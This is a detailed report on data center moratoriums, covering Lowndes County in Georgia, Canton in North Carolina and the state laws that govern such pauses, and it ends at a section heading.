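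Residents kept objecting through the spring. All five people who spoke during public comment on March 10 opposed data centers. On March 24 Tetiana Babcock, who owns land southeast of the site, alleged that someone had violated the buffer required by the rezoning and that logging trucks might have crossed onto her property. If she was right, a condition the county had presented as a safeguard was violated before construction began.

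WWALS started a petition on March 31. Its demands include a moratorium until there is a comprehensive ordinance, as well as independent evidence for developers' claims and a bond in case a data center closes early (Quarterman, *Petition*, 2026). Another demand is that no data center be next to a body of water or a neighborhood. The Coleman Road site is next to both, so no set of rules would make it acceptable to anyone who held to that demand.

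A second town hall, on April 17, focused more on electricity. The speakers were Peter Hubbard, a member of the Georgia Public Service Commission, and Craig Cupid, a candidate for another seat on it, according to WTXL's *Proposed 720 acre data center debate continues in Lowndes County*. The commission regulates Georgia Power's rates, so they were well placed to answer questions about bills, but they had no say over the zoning of Coleman Road.

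In May, County Manager Paige Dukes said the county was not approving any permits while it did its research. By July, there were "No Data Centers" signs in front yards, and dozens of people had attended a rally. On July 28, the county held a long public session on data centers. That afternoon, Dukes had asked Noll, LCAD's leader, to collect the audience's question cards and choose which ones to put to her. Quarterman, who is usually critical of the board, called the session "astonishingly forthcoming".

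Dukes told the audience that staff would draft an ordinance by about September. In its summary of the session, WWALS also credits the board's chairman, Bill Slaughter, with a "verbal moratorium". A spoken assurance may keep staff from issuing permits for a while, but it gives residents little to rely on if a developer files an application and insists on a decision.

Lowndes County residents wanted a formal six-month moratorium, as WTXL's *Residents demand moratorium on data center development* reported in August. Their neighbors had taken similar steps. Brooks County, to the west, was under a six-month moratorium, and the city of Adel, to the north, had adopted a 180-day moratorium in July. Cook County, which includes Adel, had halted solar farms, AI facilities and Bitcoin operations in December 2024 with no end date.

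The county announced on August 21 that the board would consider an interim moratorium for the unincorporated area, according to Valdosta Today's *Lowndes County to Consider Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Four days later, residents packed the chamber and the commissioners approved a 60-day moratorium. Noelle Lundy, a Valdosta State student, thanked them for the pause but told WTXL, "we don't want the data center at all," which a longer moratorium would not have given her either.

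A 60-day pause made sense if the draft really was only weeks away, and it kept pressure on staff to finish. But leaving so little room for delay was risky, because an ordinance needs public comment and a vote after staff have written it. With no application pending, a six-month pause would have delayed the landowner somewhat and perhaps reduced the landowner's bargaining power with DC BLOX. The commissioners could have ended it early if the ordinance was finished sooner.

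### Why the earlier rezoning weakened the pause

Before July 2025, Langdale needed the commissioners' votes to put a light manufacturing campus on the land. The commissioners could have refused, waited for a named buyer, or asked for a site plan first, all without a moratorium. The rezoning allowed a data center there by right and left the remaining steps mostly to staff.

A halt on permits does not reverse that. When the 60 days ended, Langdale still had the same zoning to offer a buyer.

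The board could try to take the permission back by rezoning the land again or by removing data centers from the uses allowed in the light manufacturing district. The owner obtained the permission lawfully and would probably fight either change. How far Georgia law protects him depends on its rule on vested rights. Refusing the original rezoning would have been much easier to defend than undoing it later.

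Because no company had filed plans, the pause still gave the county a chance to set rules on cooling, noise, height and buffers before the first application. Those rules could turn Langdale's spoken promise of closed-loop cooling into a legal requirement. They would also give residents who would accept a well-regulated data center most of what they had asked for. Dion had said in the winter that if a data center was coming, he wanted ordinances to keep utility customers from paying for it, but county zoning has little control over electricity rates.

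### What happened after the 60 days

The moratorium ended around October 24 with no ordinance in place. Labrada (2026) reported in *Data Center Moratorium Ends, Leaves Residents With Concerns* that on October 27 the commissioners scheduled a vote on an ordinance for December 8. The draft came out on November 2, about 14 weeks after Dukes had spoken of September.

That schedule left at least 45 days with neither a moratorium nor data center rules. If DC BLOX had applied in early November, staff would have reviewed the application under the seven conditions from 2025 and general standards that the county itself considered inadequate. The gap was probably less dangerous than it looks, because the required regional impact study would have been hard to finish before the December vote and there is no sign that the company tried to file. But the county was relying on the developer being slow. The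 six-month pause that residents requested would have lasted until late February 2027 and covered the whole period.

Residents had eight days to read the 26-page draft before the board's only November meeting. That is short for a technical document, although they had another four weeks to lobby commissioners before the vote. WWALS had feared worse. In June the group complained that the board had adopted a new alcohol ordinance without holding a hearing or publishing the draft first.

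The draft's industrial-land rule would do little to help Foxborough, because the Coleman Road land presumably qualifies as industrial after its 2025 rezoning. If the land still had its old commercial and conservation zoning, the rule would keep a data center out unless the commissioners rezoned it. Elsewhere in the county, the rule could keep data centers out of some of the seven zoning districts that now allow them.

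The rules on design would matter more there. They would require closed-loop cooling, which now depends on DC BLOX's promise, and limit buildings to 40 feet, or a few stories at most. Labrada reported that the draft also limits sound. If those limits cover fans and generators, they would fill the largest gap in the 2025 conditions.

LCAD remained skeptical through the fall. It said the board had not been open about its dealings over the project and wanted commissioners to work with residents directly. As of December 5, the commissioners were scheduled to vote on the ordinance on December 8. If they reject or postpone it and don't adopt a new moratorium, a developer could apply to build on Coleman Road in 2027 under the 2025 conditions and the general manufacturing standards.

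## Why did Canton bar data centers from its old paper-mill site for a year?

Canton's aldermen halted data center applications for a year because technology companies had begun asking about the closed paper mill before the town had decided what should replace it. The closure had eliminated about 1,000 jobs, and the mill had long polluted the Pigeon River. Many residents expected a data center to use large amounts of water and power, as the mill had, but bring back few of the jobs. No company had applied to build one, so the town could write its rules first.

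### The mill and what it left behind

The mill ran from 1908 to June 2023 and made packaging for brands such as Starbucks and Tropicana, according to *Tour offers look at shuttered Canton Mill* (Perrotti, 2026). Its last operator, Pactiv Evergreen, announced the closure without warning on March 6, 2023. When the mill closed, Haywood County, which includes Canton, lost its largest employer.

The town also lost cheap sewage treatment. For decades the mill's plant had cleaned Canton's wastewater at almost no cost to the town, according to Smoky Mountain News' *Canton secures mill site future with land purchase*. By July 2025 the town was paying the site's new owner $140,000 a month for the service, WUNC (2025) reported. That comes to about $1.7 million a year.

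Alderman Ralph Hamlett remembers the Pigeon River as dark and polluted, with pieces of white foam on it, when the mill was running. NC DEQ's *Canton Paper Mill*, the state environmental regulator's page on the site, lists eight wastewater notices of violation between July 2023 and March 2024, some linked to tests from the mill's last months. It also lists four landfills on the property and contamination from black liquor, the liquid left over from cooking wood into pulp. In February 2022 the state fined the mill $8,045 over lime dust that settled on cars and homes, though a monitor set up that October recorded no breach of the national standard for fine particles.

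The river recovered quickly once the mill stopped changing its temperature and chemistry. That recovery was less than three years old when the data center question came up, and several people at the February hearing talked about protecting it.

In early 2025 Two Banks Development, a company led by Eric Spirtas, bought the 185-acre property for $3.36 million and began planning to demolish the mill. In March 2026 the town agreed to buy about 52 of the acres.

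### Why the site would suit a data center

The mill site already has heavy electrical infrastructure, while a data center developer building on empty land may wait years for a utility to add lines and substations. Duke Energy, the local electric utility, made an estimated several million dollars a month selling power to the mill, Smoky Mountain News reported, so it also has a reason to want another large customer there.

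The site's other utilities would also be useful to a data center. Large gas lines could fuel on-site generators if the grid could not supply enough power. A data center that cools its servers by evaporating water needs a large water supply. It also needs a sewer, because minerals build up in the remaining water, which the operator has to flush out regularly. The nearby interstate makes it easier to deliver transformers and other heavy equipment.

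Flooding is the site's biggest drawback. The property straddles the river, which flooded badly in 2004, 2021 and 2024. In 2024, Hurricane Helene raised the river above 25 feet and submerged the mill, according to The Spokesman-Review. Perrotti reported from a tour that the water rose a few feet above all the marks workers had made on a basement column to record earlier floods.

A developer would have to raise the servers, electrical equipment and fuel tanks above that level or build on the highest part of the site. Luke Williams, a former mill engineer who now works for Two Banks, said it was in a sense a blessing that the mill was idle during Helene, because otherwise its oils and chemicals would have washed into the river. A flood could also wash diesel into the river from the tanks for a data center's backup generators.

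The sewer capacity is also less certain than it looks, because the town plans to replace the large treatment plant left from the mill with one designed for at least 2 million gallons a day. A company that wanted to discharge a lot of cooling water would need to know how much of that capacity the town would sell it.

### From a rumor to a hearing

Mayor Zeb Smathers said technology companies had repeatedly asked about the mill site, according to WUNC's *Town of Canton is the latest to consider banning crypto mining* (2026). He called most of the inquiries preliminary. The companies asked what electrical connection and how much water the town could offer.

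Residents heard about the idea separately. Tom Tomaka, who had worked for IBM for 25 years, met a Duke Energy business development employee at a social event. Tomaka told Smoky Mountain News that the employee said he was aware that a data center "was being planned for the site". Tomaka began discussing his concerns with a small group in December 2025.

The remark is secondhand, and nobody has publicly identified the employee. It fits with the inquiries Smathers described, but a utility's sales staff may hear about many projects that never go beyond a phone call. Spirtas said in February that he was in early talks with several parties about various uses and that it was too early to discuss any particular one. He did not say whether the parties included a data center company.

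Chelsea White-Hoglen, an organizer from nearby Waynesville, contacted Tomaka, and they started a group chat. She and others then held two teach-ins (informal public lessons on a disputed issue), one online and one on February 8 at Hive House Commons. More than 100 people took part in the two.

Town officials had also heard conflicting information about a data center, which Tomaka said was why they agreed to consider a moratorium, according to 828newsNOW. One widely shared post warned of harm to the region's water and air, although nobody had published an environmental study of a data center at the site.

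The aldermen took the first formal step on January 22, when they voted unanimously to hold a public hearing. Town of Canton's *January 22 2026 Minutes* (2026) show that the town manager confirmed to Smathers that a moratorium would freeze new applications. Mark Pless, the area's Republican state representative, told the board he was not a fan of moratoriums but supported its decision on this one. He called it a good opportunity for Canton to know its future.

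No one spoke during the public comment period that evening, but twenty days later more people wanted to speak than the room could hold.

No company had filed an application by then, and *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory, found none in the town's records as of April. The town has not accepted applications since February 11, so the lack of later ones is a poor measure of companies' interest.

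### The hearing on February 11

Canton's government has worked out of trailers since Tropical Storm Fred flooded the town in August 2021. The fire code allowed only 49 people at a time into the double-wide trailer where the board met, so more than 100 others lined up outside in the cold and listened through a loudspeaker. Nearly four dozen people spoke over two hours, and only two clearly opposed the moratorium.

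One of the two was Jared Black, a union electrician from Canton who works at a Facebook data center in Forest City, more than 50 miles to the east. He said he would like to see one in Canton and disputed the claim that data centers create no jobs. "When I get there in the morning, the parking lot's pretty full," he said.

Black was one of the few speakers with firsthand experience of a large data center. His account of a full parking lot refutes the idea that data centers employ nobody. But he did not say how many of the workers were permanent, and some may have been contractors who would leave when a building or an upgrade was finished. Still, a long series of construction jobs can be worth a lot to electricians like him, even if few people stay on afterward.

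His mother, Robin Black, an accountant and longtime Canton resident, wanted more industry on the mill site and did not think it was suitable for housing after decades of pollution. "We can't ban everything," she said. Canton had recently raised its water and sewer rates sharply after putting off repairs for years, and she hoped the town would find another huge water customer so that her rates would not jump again.

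The state's records support her doubts about housing. The property is in North Carolina's brownfields program, which protects new owners from liability for old contamination and usually limits how they can use the land. Industry is an obvious use for such land, but her argument supports a factory as much as a data center, and most of the moratorium's supporters would have welcomed a factory. Anthony Rickman, a former mill worker who worried that a data center would not replace the lost jobs, asked the board for "some type of light industry".

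Her argument about water rates is sound but incomplete. Much of the cost of a water system is in pipes and treatment plants, which the town has to pay for however much water it sells, so a large new customer can keep everyone else's rates down. But a data center would keep rates down mainly by using a lot of water, which is what many of the other speakers feared. Tabbitha Ross, a farmer, recalled that the mill's demand had sometimes interrupted the town's supply. A data center with closed-loop cooling would strain the supply less but would also pay much smaller water bills.

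Randall Barnes of Waynesville spoke first and made the broadest case for the moratorium. He argued that data centers employ few people once construction ends, push up electricity rates and receive generous tax exemptions. He also thought the industry was a bubble that would leave obsolete buildings when it burst. Canton had particular reason to worry about that because it was still dealing with the remains of its closed paper mill.

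Two environmental groups, MountainTrue and the Southern Environmental Law Center, sent a joint letter (MountainTrue, 2026). They raised the usual objections, including noise around the clock, air pollution from power generation and heat that could raise the risk of fire. They acknowledged the hardship that the mill's closure had caused but said that a data center "would not meaningfully address that hardship". They added that converting the site could prevent the town from finding a use for it that respected its history and protected the river.

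The letter's evidence is uneven. It relies heavily on an Earthjustice and Sierra Club report about cryptocurrency mining, including for its claims about jobs and fire risk. It also quotes a neighbor of a mine in Cherokee County, North Carolina, that had become notorious in the region for its noise. But a mine can be a row of containers with fans on the outside, and it usually needs fewer staff than a data center. The groups were more convincing when they argued that Canton should make the decision deliberately and in public. They offered to help the town write its rules.

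### Why each board member voted yes

The vote was unanimous, but the board members did not all give the same kind of reason.

Mayor Pro Tem Gail Mull had worked at the mill for 30 years and later served as secretary of the steelworkers' union. She said she could not in good conscience agree to bring data centers to Canton. Hamlett, a retired professor of political communication, cited the river's history and the huge cleanup the mill site now needs. He did not want future generations to ask why the board had failed to pause and weigh the harms.

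Kristina Proctor defended the board's record on business and said it would be hard to find a more supportive one in the region. But she said the town was "not a playground" for ideas whose long-term effects were unclear. Tim Shepard called the moratorium a pause to gather data and shape policy, because Canton would get only a few chances to get its future right after the mill. (WHQR attributes almost the same sentence to Smathers.)

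Smathers called the threat from data centers "dangerous, unpredictable, and disruptive", but conceded that they could bring a limited number of jobs and enlarge the tax base. Before the hearing, he told WUNC that the town's job was to find ways to say yes to businesses and that a balance was possible, but that Canton would not sacrifice its water and natural resources for money.

Shepard's argument is the best one for a temporary halt. A data center would occupy the land for decades, while waiting a year does little harm when nobody has applied. The argument requires only that the town doesn't yet know whether a data center would be bad for Canton. Mull's reason, by contrast, would justify a permanent ban. If the board follows Smathers and looks for a balance, it might allow a small data center with strict limits on water and noise. The unanimous vote therefore left open what the permanent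 rules should say.

### What the ordinance halts

The ordinance covers what the town calls high-impact or high-intensity digital facilities. Town of Canton's *A Resolution Calling for a Public Hearing on a Proposed Moratorium Ordinance* (2026) names three kinds: data centers, cryptocurrency mining facilities and server farms. A server farm is a large group of servers in one place, which is almost the same thing as a data center. Naming both makes it harder for a developer to avoid the moratorium by using a different label.

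Unlike Cobb County's draft rules, the resolution sets no minimum size. Canton can probably manage without one for a year, but its permanent rules will need a threshold that exempts ordinary companies' server rooms.

The halt covers every kind of development permit for these facilities, so it stops a project at the first stage. The mill site is the obvious target, but the halt also applies to other land in Canton.

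The town had received inquiries about high-impact digital operations, according to the moratorium's text. In the resolution, the town said it wanted to study their effects on public infrastructure, environmental resources, neighboring land uses and the character of the community. It would then consider changes to its Unified Development Ordinance, which contains its zoning rules. The town acted under the state law on development moratoriums, which required a public hearing first.

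Canton had imposed a moratorium on the site before. Within months of the mill's closure, the town paused large industrial projects to study the property and the limits of its infrastructure, Smoky Mountain News reported. The 2026 measure is narrower. A company could still apply to make furniture or machine parts at the mill site, which fits the board's claim that it was open to business.

### What neighboring governments did

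Three other governments in Haywood County have also acted, two of them more than two years before Canton:

| Place | Date | Kind of measure | Data centers | Cryptocurrency mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haywood County | November 1, 2023 | Permanent rules | Allowed, with limits on location, water and energy | Allowed, with the same kinds of limits |
| Waynesville | November 14, 2023 | Permanent zoning rules | Commercial and industrial districts only | Prohibited everywhere in town |
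| Canton | February 11, 2026 | 12-month moratorium | Applications halted | Applications halted |
| Clyde | April 16, 2026 | 12-month moratorium | Applications halted, including for expansions | Not named in the clause that imposes the halt |

Haywood County has no zoning outside the towns, and its spokesman, Dillon Huffman, told WUNC that this meant it could not ban such industries altogether. Instead, the commissioners strengthened an ordinance on high-impact development. It keeps these facilities away from certain neighbors, requires setbacks, buffers and screening, and requires a permit for projects that exceed its limits. The Town of Waynesville's research list for its planning board includes schools, hospitals and retirement homes among the places the county planned to protect.

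Commissioner Tommy Long, who championed the county's changes, used to work at the mill and has a background in electronics. He applauded Canton's moratorium and argued that if one data center took most of the electric capacity at the mill site, little would be left for anyone else who wanted to build there. Few people at the hearing had raised this objection. It is more serious for Canton than for a town with plenty of industrial land, because the site's utilities are much of what Canton can offer an employer. The public doesn't know how large the data center would be or whether Duke could add capacity, and both affect how much the objection matters.

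Waynesville's planners were first concerned about noise. Elizabeth Teague, the town's development services director, said she became more worried about the wider environmental effects as she researched the issue. Much of the reading was about cryptocurrency mines, including the one in Cherokee County, and the town eventually regulated mines more strictly than data centers. Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds* describes the data centers that Waynesville still allows as generally smaller ones that serve a single company.

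Neither set of rules covered the mill site, which is under Canton's jurisdiction. Copying Waynesville's rule instead of adopting a moratorium would have done little good, because that rule confines data centers to industrial land and the land that worried people was a former paper mill. Canton would have to decide whether to allow data centers there, and at what size, which is a harder question than Waynesville had to answer.

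Clyde, just downriver, followed Canton's example. Amy Russell, a member of Clyde's governing board, attended the Canton hearing and said her town would probably consider a moratorium in April. At Clyde's hearing, Mayor Jim Trantham asked whether anyone favored data centers, and nobody came forward.

Clyde's moratorium has little effect. No company had inquired about building there, and the town limits are a circle one mile across, covering about 500 acres. A site as large as Canton's mill would take up more than a third of the town, and much of the land by the river floods. Residents faced a greater risk from a data center just outside the limits, where the moratorium does not apply.

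Several speakers asked for a multiyear or permanent pause. Frank Lay, Clyde's mayor pro tem and an attorney, told them that a year was "sort of the outside limit" for a moratorium meant to allow research. He also warned that the state legislature could take away local control over data centers. None of the area's legislative candidates reached by Smoky Mountain News supported taking away that control.

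### The land since the vote

Three weeks after the hearing, Canton gained a stronger kind of control over part of the site. On March 4 the board agreed to buy two parcels from Two Banks for $14 million, with money from the state:

- **The chip yard and warehouse.** This parcel of about 26 acres costs $12.5 million, and the sale was due to close by March 24. The town will build its new wastewater plant on the yard where the mill stored wood chips.
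- **The old wastewater plant.** This parcel is also about 26 acres and costs $1.5 million. The town will take it over once the new plant is working, no later than 2031, and may turn it into a greenway or space for floodwater.

The town is paying more than four times as much for 52 acres as Two Banks paid for the whole property. The prices are hard to compare, because Two Banks also took on the demolition and had to keep treating the town's sewage. But Canton had little bargaining power, because it depended on a private plant to treat its sewage and the chip yard was the best place it had found for a new plant.

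As a landowner, the town can refuse to sell or lease to a data center company even if its zoning would allow the project. That matters most for the warehouse, which has almost 150,000 square feet. Smathers wants manufacturing jobs there. David Francis, who works for two local economic development groups, showed the building to possible tenants 18 times in 2025. That suggests some demand, but the town had not announced a tenant when it approved the purchase.

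If the first sale closed on time, Two Banks still has about 159 acres and will have about 133 after the second. Its plans for this land remain vague. Before the purchase, Spirtas talked about reviving some manufacturing at the site, according to Carolina Public Press. Smoky Mountain News reported that he promised a master plan within six months after the purchase.

In August 2026, with demolition under way, the company was still describing only the principles that might guide its plans. These included strengthening the local economy, working with nature and investing in lasting quality (Perrotti, 2026, *Community planning sessions zero in on Canton’s future*). A developer could claim to follow them with almost any project. Spirtas has promised that whatever comes next will put the community's interests first, but he has not publicly ruled out a data center.

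People at one of the August planning sessions mostly hoped for a walkable site with room for nature. A fenced data center would be hard to reconcile with that, but so would many kinds of factory. The town will have to choose between what they hoped for and industrial development on at least some of the land.

### What has to happen by February 2027

Canton is making that choice through a comprehensive plan, a guide to how the town should grow over the next 20 to 25 years. Consultants finished the final draft on October 20, and the aldermen discussed it on November 10. A public hearing is scheduled for December 17, with a vote to follow, according to *Canton’s new course* (Perrotti, 2026). Town leaders stayed out of the drafting to keep it objective, and Smathers said he first saw the plan in November.

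In the consultants' survey, 83 percent of residents supported investment in parks, trails and open space. But when respondents had to name a top priority, 47 percent chose infrastructure and transportation, and 29 percent chose parks, trails and open space.

Adopting the plan will not by itself keep a data center out. The Town of Canton's *Our Vision* explains that the plan sets the goals, while the zoning code sets the legal standards for land use. The town is updating its zoning as part of the same project, so the permanent data center rules could go into that update or a separate amendment. As of December 5, there was no sign of a draft of either that included data center rules.

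The moratorium's 12 months end on February 11, 2027, eight weeks after the December hearing. In those eight weeks, the town would have to draft the rules, give public notice, hold another hearing and vote. That is possible for a short amendment but tight for a new zoning code, especially over the holidays. The aldermen could pass the data center rules first and finish the rest of the code later. They could also try to extend the moratorium, although Lay's advice in Clyde suggests that a second year would be harder to defend than the first.

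If the moratorium expires before the town has new rules, a company could apply to build a data center on Two Banks' part of the site under the existing development code. The town would still control any land it had bought by then, including the warehouse if the first sale has closed.

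## What may a county or town lawfully pause?

Counties and towns in both states may stop taking data center applications for a limited time while they write rules, but they cannot use the pause to stop a developer who already has a vested right to build. North Carolina sets the conditions for a pause in one detailed statute. Georgia has no such statute, so its local governments rely on the state constitution, a law on zoning procedure and court decisions. North Carolina also limits the permanent rules a town may adopt afterward, and those limits could be a bigger legal problem for Canton than the law on moratoria.

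### North Carolina's conditions for a pause

North Carolina General Statute 160D-107, *Moratoria*, lets local governments pause "any development approval required by law", including zoning permits, site plan approvals, special use permits and building permits. They may not pause approvals in order to write new rules for residential uses.

The statute sets no maximum length. A moratorium must be reasonable for the conditions that prompted it and may last no longer than the government needs to resolve them. So the one-year maximum cited by Clyde's mayor pro tem was a lawyer's judgment of what a court would accept.

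Some boards halt rezonings as well. Jackson County, which borders Canton's county, did so in August 2026 (Perri, 2026, *Jackson implements data center moratorium*). Halting rezonings adds little protection, since an elected board can refuse one at any time, but it spares the board a dispute over each request.

The board has to hold a public hearing before adopting a moratorium, unless there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety. For a moratorium of 60 days or less, one newspaper notice at least seven days ahead is enough. According to *Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady, 2023), a guide from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, a longer moratorium needs the same notice as a zoning change, which must be published twice. Extending a short moratorium past 60 days also requires the fuller notice.

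The ordinance must also describe the problem, the alternatives the board considered, and why they were inadequate. It must list the approvals it halts and state how halting them will help. It must include an end date, a justification for that date, and a schedule of the work the government will do in the meantime.

Gates County's *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers* is an example from northeastern North Carolina. The county considered relying on its existing permits or amending its zoning case by case, but rejected both because neither would supply standards for noise, utility capacity or setbacks. Its one-year schedule gives four months to studying the effects of data centers, about two to drafting rules, four to workshops and planning board meetings, and the rest to hearings and a vote. The weakest part is the justification for the length,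 a single sentence calling one year reasonably necessary.

### Which projects a North Carolina pause cannot stop

Unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety, a moratorium does not apply to:

- a project with a valid building permit
- a project whose special use permit application the government has accepted as complete
- development in an approved site-specific vesting plan, which protects a particular design for a set time
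- development on which the owner has already spent substantial sums, relying in good faith on a valid earlier approval
- a subdivision plan that the government accepted for review before it called the moratorium hearing

Lee County officials said in the fall of 2026 that no moratorium could stop a data center project already under way, according to Sandhills News' *Lee County says moratorium can't stop data center* (2026).

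A moratorium delays projects that are not exempt. But under a rule called permit choice, a developer who files a complete application before the moratorium starts can choose the old rules when processing resumes.

To extend a moratorium, the government must have taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised, and new facts must justify more time. Charlotte's extension may be open to challenge on both points. The city originally planned 75 days of study and another 75 to propose code changes. When the council voted for more time in October, a task force was still working on its recommendations and the city still planned to bring in a consultant for the policy language. The city had held six public sessions and commissioned a report on environmental effects, so it can show it did real work. It would have more difficulty explaining which new facts justified an extension of more than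 11 months, over twice the length of the original pause.

Canton would face the same test in February 2027. Its aldermen could cite a year of work on the comprehensive plan, but a landowner could reply that the town had promised data center rules in the ordinance and had not drafted any.

Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it, and the courts must give the case priority. The government has to prove that it followed the required procedure, so a carelessly drafted moratorium could be blocked even if there was a good reason for the pause.

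### The 2024 limit on what comes afterward

In December 2024 North Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto to pass Session Law 2024-57, a hurricane relief act that also tightened the state's limit on downzoning. Downzoning means changing the rules so that owners can do less with their land. Local governments could previously do this on their own initiative. The law now bars any such change "without the written consent of all property owners" affected, according to the text quoted in ECO TIP West LLC's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over another county's data center moratorium.

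The law counts three things as downzoning:

| Type of downzoning | What it could mean for data center rules |
|---|---|
| Lowering the density of development the land allows | Large setbacks or low height limits might count if they sharply reduce what an owner can build |
| Reducing the number of uses the zoning permits | Removing data centers from a district that now allows them is the clearest case |
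| Making something on nonresidential land nonconforming, so that it no longer meets the rules | New standards could do this to a data center that already exists |

A North Carolina county can lawfully pause data centers for a year but may then need an industrial landowner's written consent to keep them out. Requiring a special use permit for a use now allowed by right would still leave the use possible, but the owner would no longer be certain of approval. ECO TIP argues that this is downzoning too.

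The limit matters less where the zoning code never allowed data centers. Jackson County's code doesn't clearly define them, so the county could argue that a restriction doesn't take away a use the code allowed. A landowner would probably reply, as Cobb's staff reasoned, that a data center is a kind of warehouse or utility and was therefore already allowed.

Jackson's planning director, Michael Poston, told commissioners that these questions arise "once you get a data center into your jurisdiction". He is partly right, because standards adopted before the first data center arrives cannot make an existing one nonconforming. But the law also protects permitted uses on empty land, so acting early solves only part of the problem.

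In October, Davidson County's commissioners adopted stricter data center rules and rejected a moratorium (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*). Rejecting the moratorium avoids any dispute over the moratorium statute, but the downzoning limit still applies to the rules.

What Canton may do depends largely on whether the mill site's current zoning allows data centers. If it does, Two Banks could refuse to consent to a rule prohibiting them on its land. The town could consent for any parcels it owns. Waynesville banned cryptocurrency mining in 2023, before the legislature tightened the law, so its ban is an uncertain model for Canton.

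### The Chatham County lawsuit

Chatham County, southwest of Raleigh, adopted a 12-month moratorium on February 11, 2026, the same day as Canton and under the same statute. The county wanted time to study best practices and set standards before approving any projects, according to its *Data Center Moratorium*. Unlike Canton, the county already had a developer with a project.

ECO TIP West owns more than 400 acres in the Moncure Megasite, an area zoned for heavy industry. It planned to build a data center of about 750 MW there, partly for cryptocurrency mining. On April 23 it sued to overturn the moratorium or, failing that, to have its project declared exempt. It also asked for damages and attorney's fees.

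ECO TIP West LLC's best evidence is a letter from Chatham County's planning director. The county's zoning code allows "data processing, hosting and related services" by right on heavy industrial land with public water and sewer. In October 2025, Duke Energy wanted proof of the zoning before it would keep the project's place in line for power, and on October 30 the planning director confirmed in writing that the use was allowed by right on nine parcels. The company alleges that less than three months later, the county manager told the commissioners there were no active applications or projects that a moratorium might affect.

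The company also says it spent more than $11.3 million in reliance on earlier approvals. This claim is harder to judge. The local permits it lists from 2022 and 2023 were mainly for demolition, grading, stormwater, and water and sewer lines, most of which a factory would also have needed. The county could reasonably argue that the company was preparing an industrial park and chose a data center later. But the state's definition of development includes demolition and grading, and the exemption does not expressly require the earlier approval to name the final use.

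ECO TIP filed a site plan at 3:09 p.m. on the day of the hearing, before the commissioners voted. If the plan was a complete application for a required approval, permit choice would let the company build under the old rules. The company weakened this argument by pointing out that the zoning code does not require the review, although staff had told it to apply.

The company's criticisms of the ordinance vary in strength. The county wrote that it had "looked at alternative solutions to a moratorium but found none", without naming any. That seems a serious defect, since the statute requires the county to explain why the alternatives would not work. The company also claims that the ordinance halts "new zoning regulation" when it should halt development approvals. In context, though, the phrase seems to describe when the moratorium will end, and a later section applies the moratorium to all development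 approvals.

ECO TIP also argues that the county has no power to regulate electricity or water supply and so could not declare a pause to write such rules. Even if that is right, noise and buffers are ordinary subjects for zoning, and the county listed noise as a concern in its presentation at the hearing.

The downzoning claim could affect the most places. ECO TIP argues that the moratorium was the first step in removing a by-right use, so the county was unlawfully "initiating" a downzoning. If courts accepted that argument broadly, towns could rarely pause a use their code already allows, which is when they most need a pause. A judge would have good reason to interpret the moratorium and downzoning laws so that both keep their effect.

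By September a state judge had ruled for the company. The headline of Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* suggests that the pause stayed in force for other developers, but the summary says the judge "rejected" the moratorium, which could mean that it ended for everyone. The headline is more specific and probably more reliable. A trial judge's ruling does not bind judges in other counties, but lawyers advising other boards will notice it.

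A ruling based on ECO TIP's spending or its letter would have little effect on Canton, where nobody has obtained approval for a data center. But a ruling based on the downzoning law would threaten Canton's pause if the town's code already allowed data centers at the mill.

### Why some North Carolina boards held back

In Forsyth County, which includes Winston-Salem, a proposed moratorium failed around the start of October after the county attorney raised concerns about legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Residents there had been fighting a hyperscale data center on 129 acres in the town of Rural Hall. The project needed a rezoning, which the planning board recommended denying in June (WFAE, 2026, *Planning Board recommends denying rezoning for proposed Rural Hall data center*).

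The Rural Hall project needed a vote anyway, so the failed proposal mattered less there than on any land in the county where a data center is already a by-right use. Rural Hall's council had opposed the project unanimously, but Mayor Terry Bennett told residents that the town had no legal authority to adopt a moratorium, WFAE (2026) reported in April. This is probably because the county makes the final decision on the rezoning, and a town can't pause approvals that another government issues.

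Chowan County's commissioners voted three to two for a data center moratorium lasting through November 2027, after opponents warned of lawsuits and questioned its length, according to Layton (2026) in *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*.

County officials elsewhere have warned against using a pause as a ban. The Alamance News reported that Rik Stevens, Alamance County's attorney, told commissioners, "It is not a pause for the sake of taking a pause," and said the county had to act during it. McDowell County's manager said his county could not ban data centers at all, according to McDowell News' *Commissioners OK 6-month data center moratorium*. In Canton, board member Tim Shepard's reason for a pause fits that advice much better than fellow member Gail Mull's.

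Approving a project can also lead to a legal fight. Stokes County rezoned land for a hyperscale data center in January 2026 against its planning board's advice, and lost the rezoning after a legal challenge. The developer took steps to reapply. But WHQR's *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium* (2026) reported that in July the commissioners refused a six-month moratorium that the planning board had recommended.

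### Where Georgia's power to pause comes from

Georgia's constitution gives zoning power directly to counties and cities and lets the legislature set procedures for using it. The main procedural law is the Zoning Procedures Law. Georgia has no equivalent of North Carolina's list of required statements and exempt projects, so local governments work out the limits on a moratorium from court cases.

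The City of Savannah interpreted those cases in its own moratorium ordinance. It cites *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems*, a 2001 Georgia Supreme Court decision, as authority for a temporary, reasonable and limited moratorium that preserves the status quo while a city prepares rules. It reads *Davidson Mineral Properties v. Monroe County* (1987) as limiting that power by barring officials from having uncontrolled discretion over who gets permission. It also cites *DeKalb County v. Townsend Associates* for the principle that evidence must support the need for a restriction.

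Savannah's lawyers wrote these passages to defend the ordinance, and a judge could read the cases more narrowly. Still, the city followed its own advice closely. It capped the moratorium at 215 days, including any extension, and set criteria for exceptions so that the city manager could not simply favor one developer. An applicant must meet all the criteria, including proof that refusal would leave the land with no economically viable use.

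Cobb's pause will last about a year, much longer than Savannah's limit. The original 180 days are easy to defend because the county had no data center rules and nobody had applied. The second 180 days would be harder to justify in court, especially because staff had a draft ordinance ready less than four weeks after the extension. A challenge is unlikely unless someone wants to build there before February.

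Georgia's courts are also likely to be wary of local rules on power supply. Savannah's ordinance states that it does not regulate electricity generation or distribution, to avoid a conflict with the Georgia Public Service Commission. Cobb and Lowndes can regulate a data center's on-site operations, such as generator noise, with much less risk.

### Notice, hearings and the Jones County mistake

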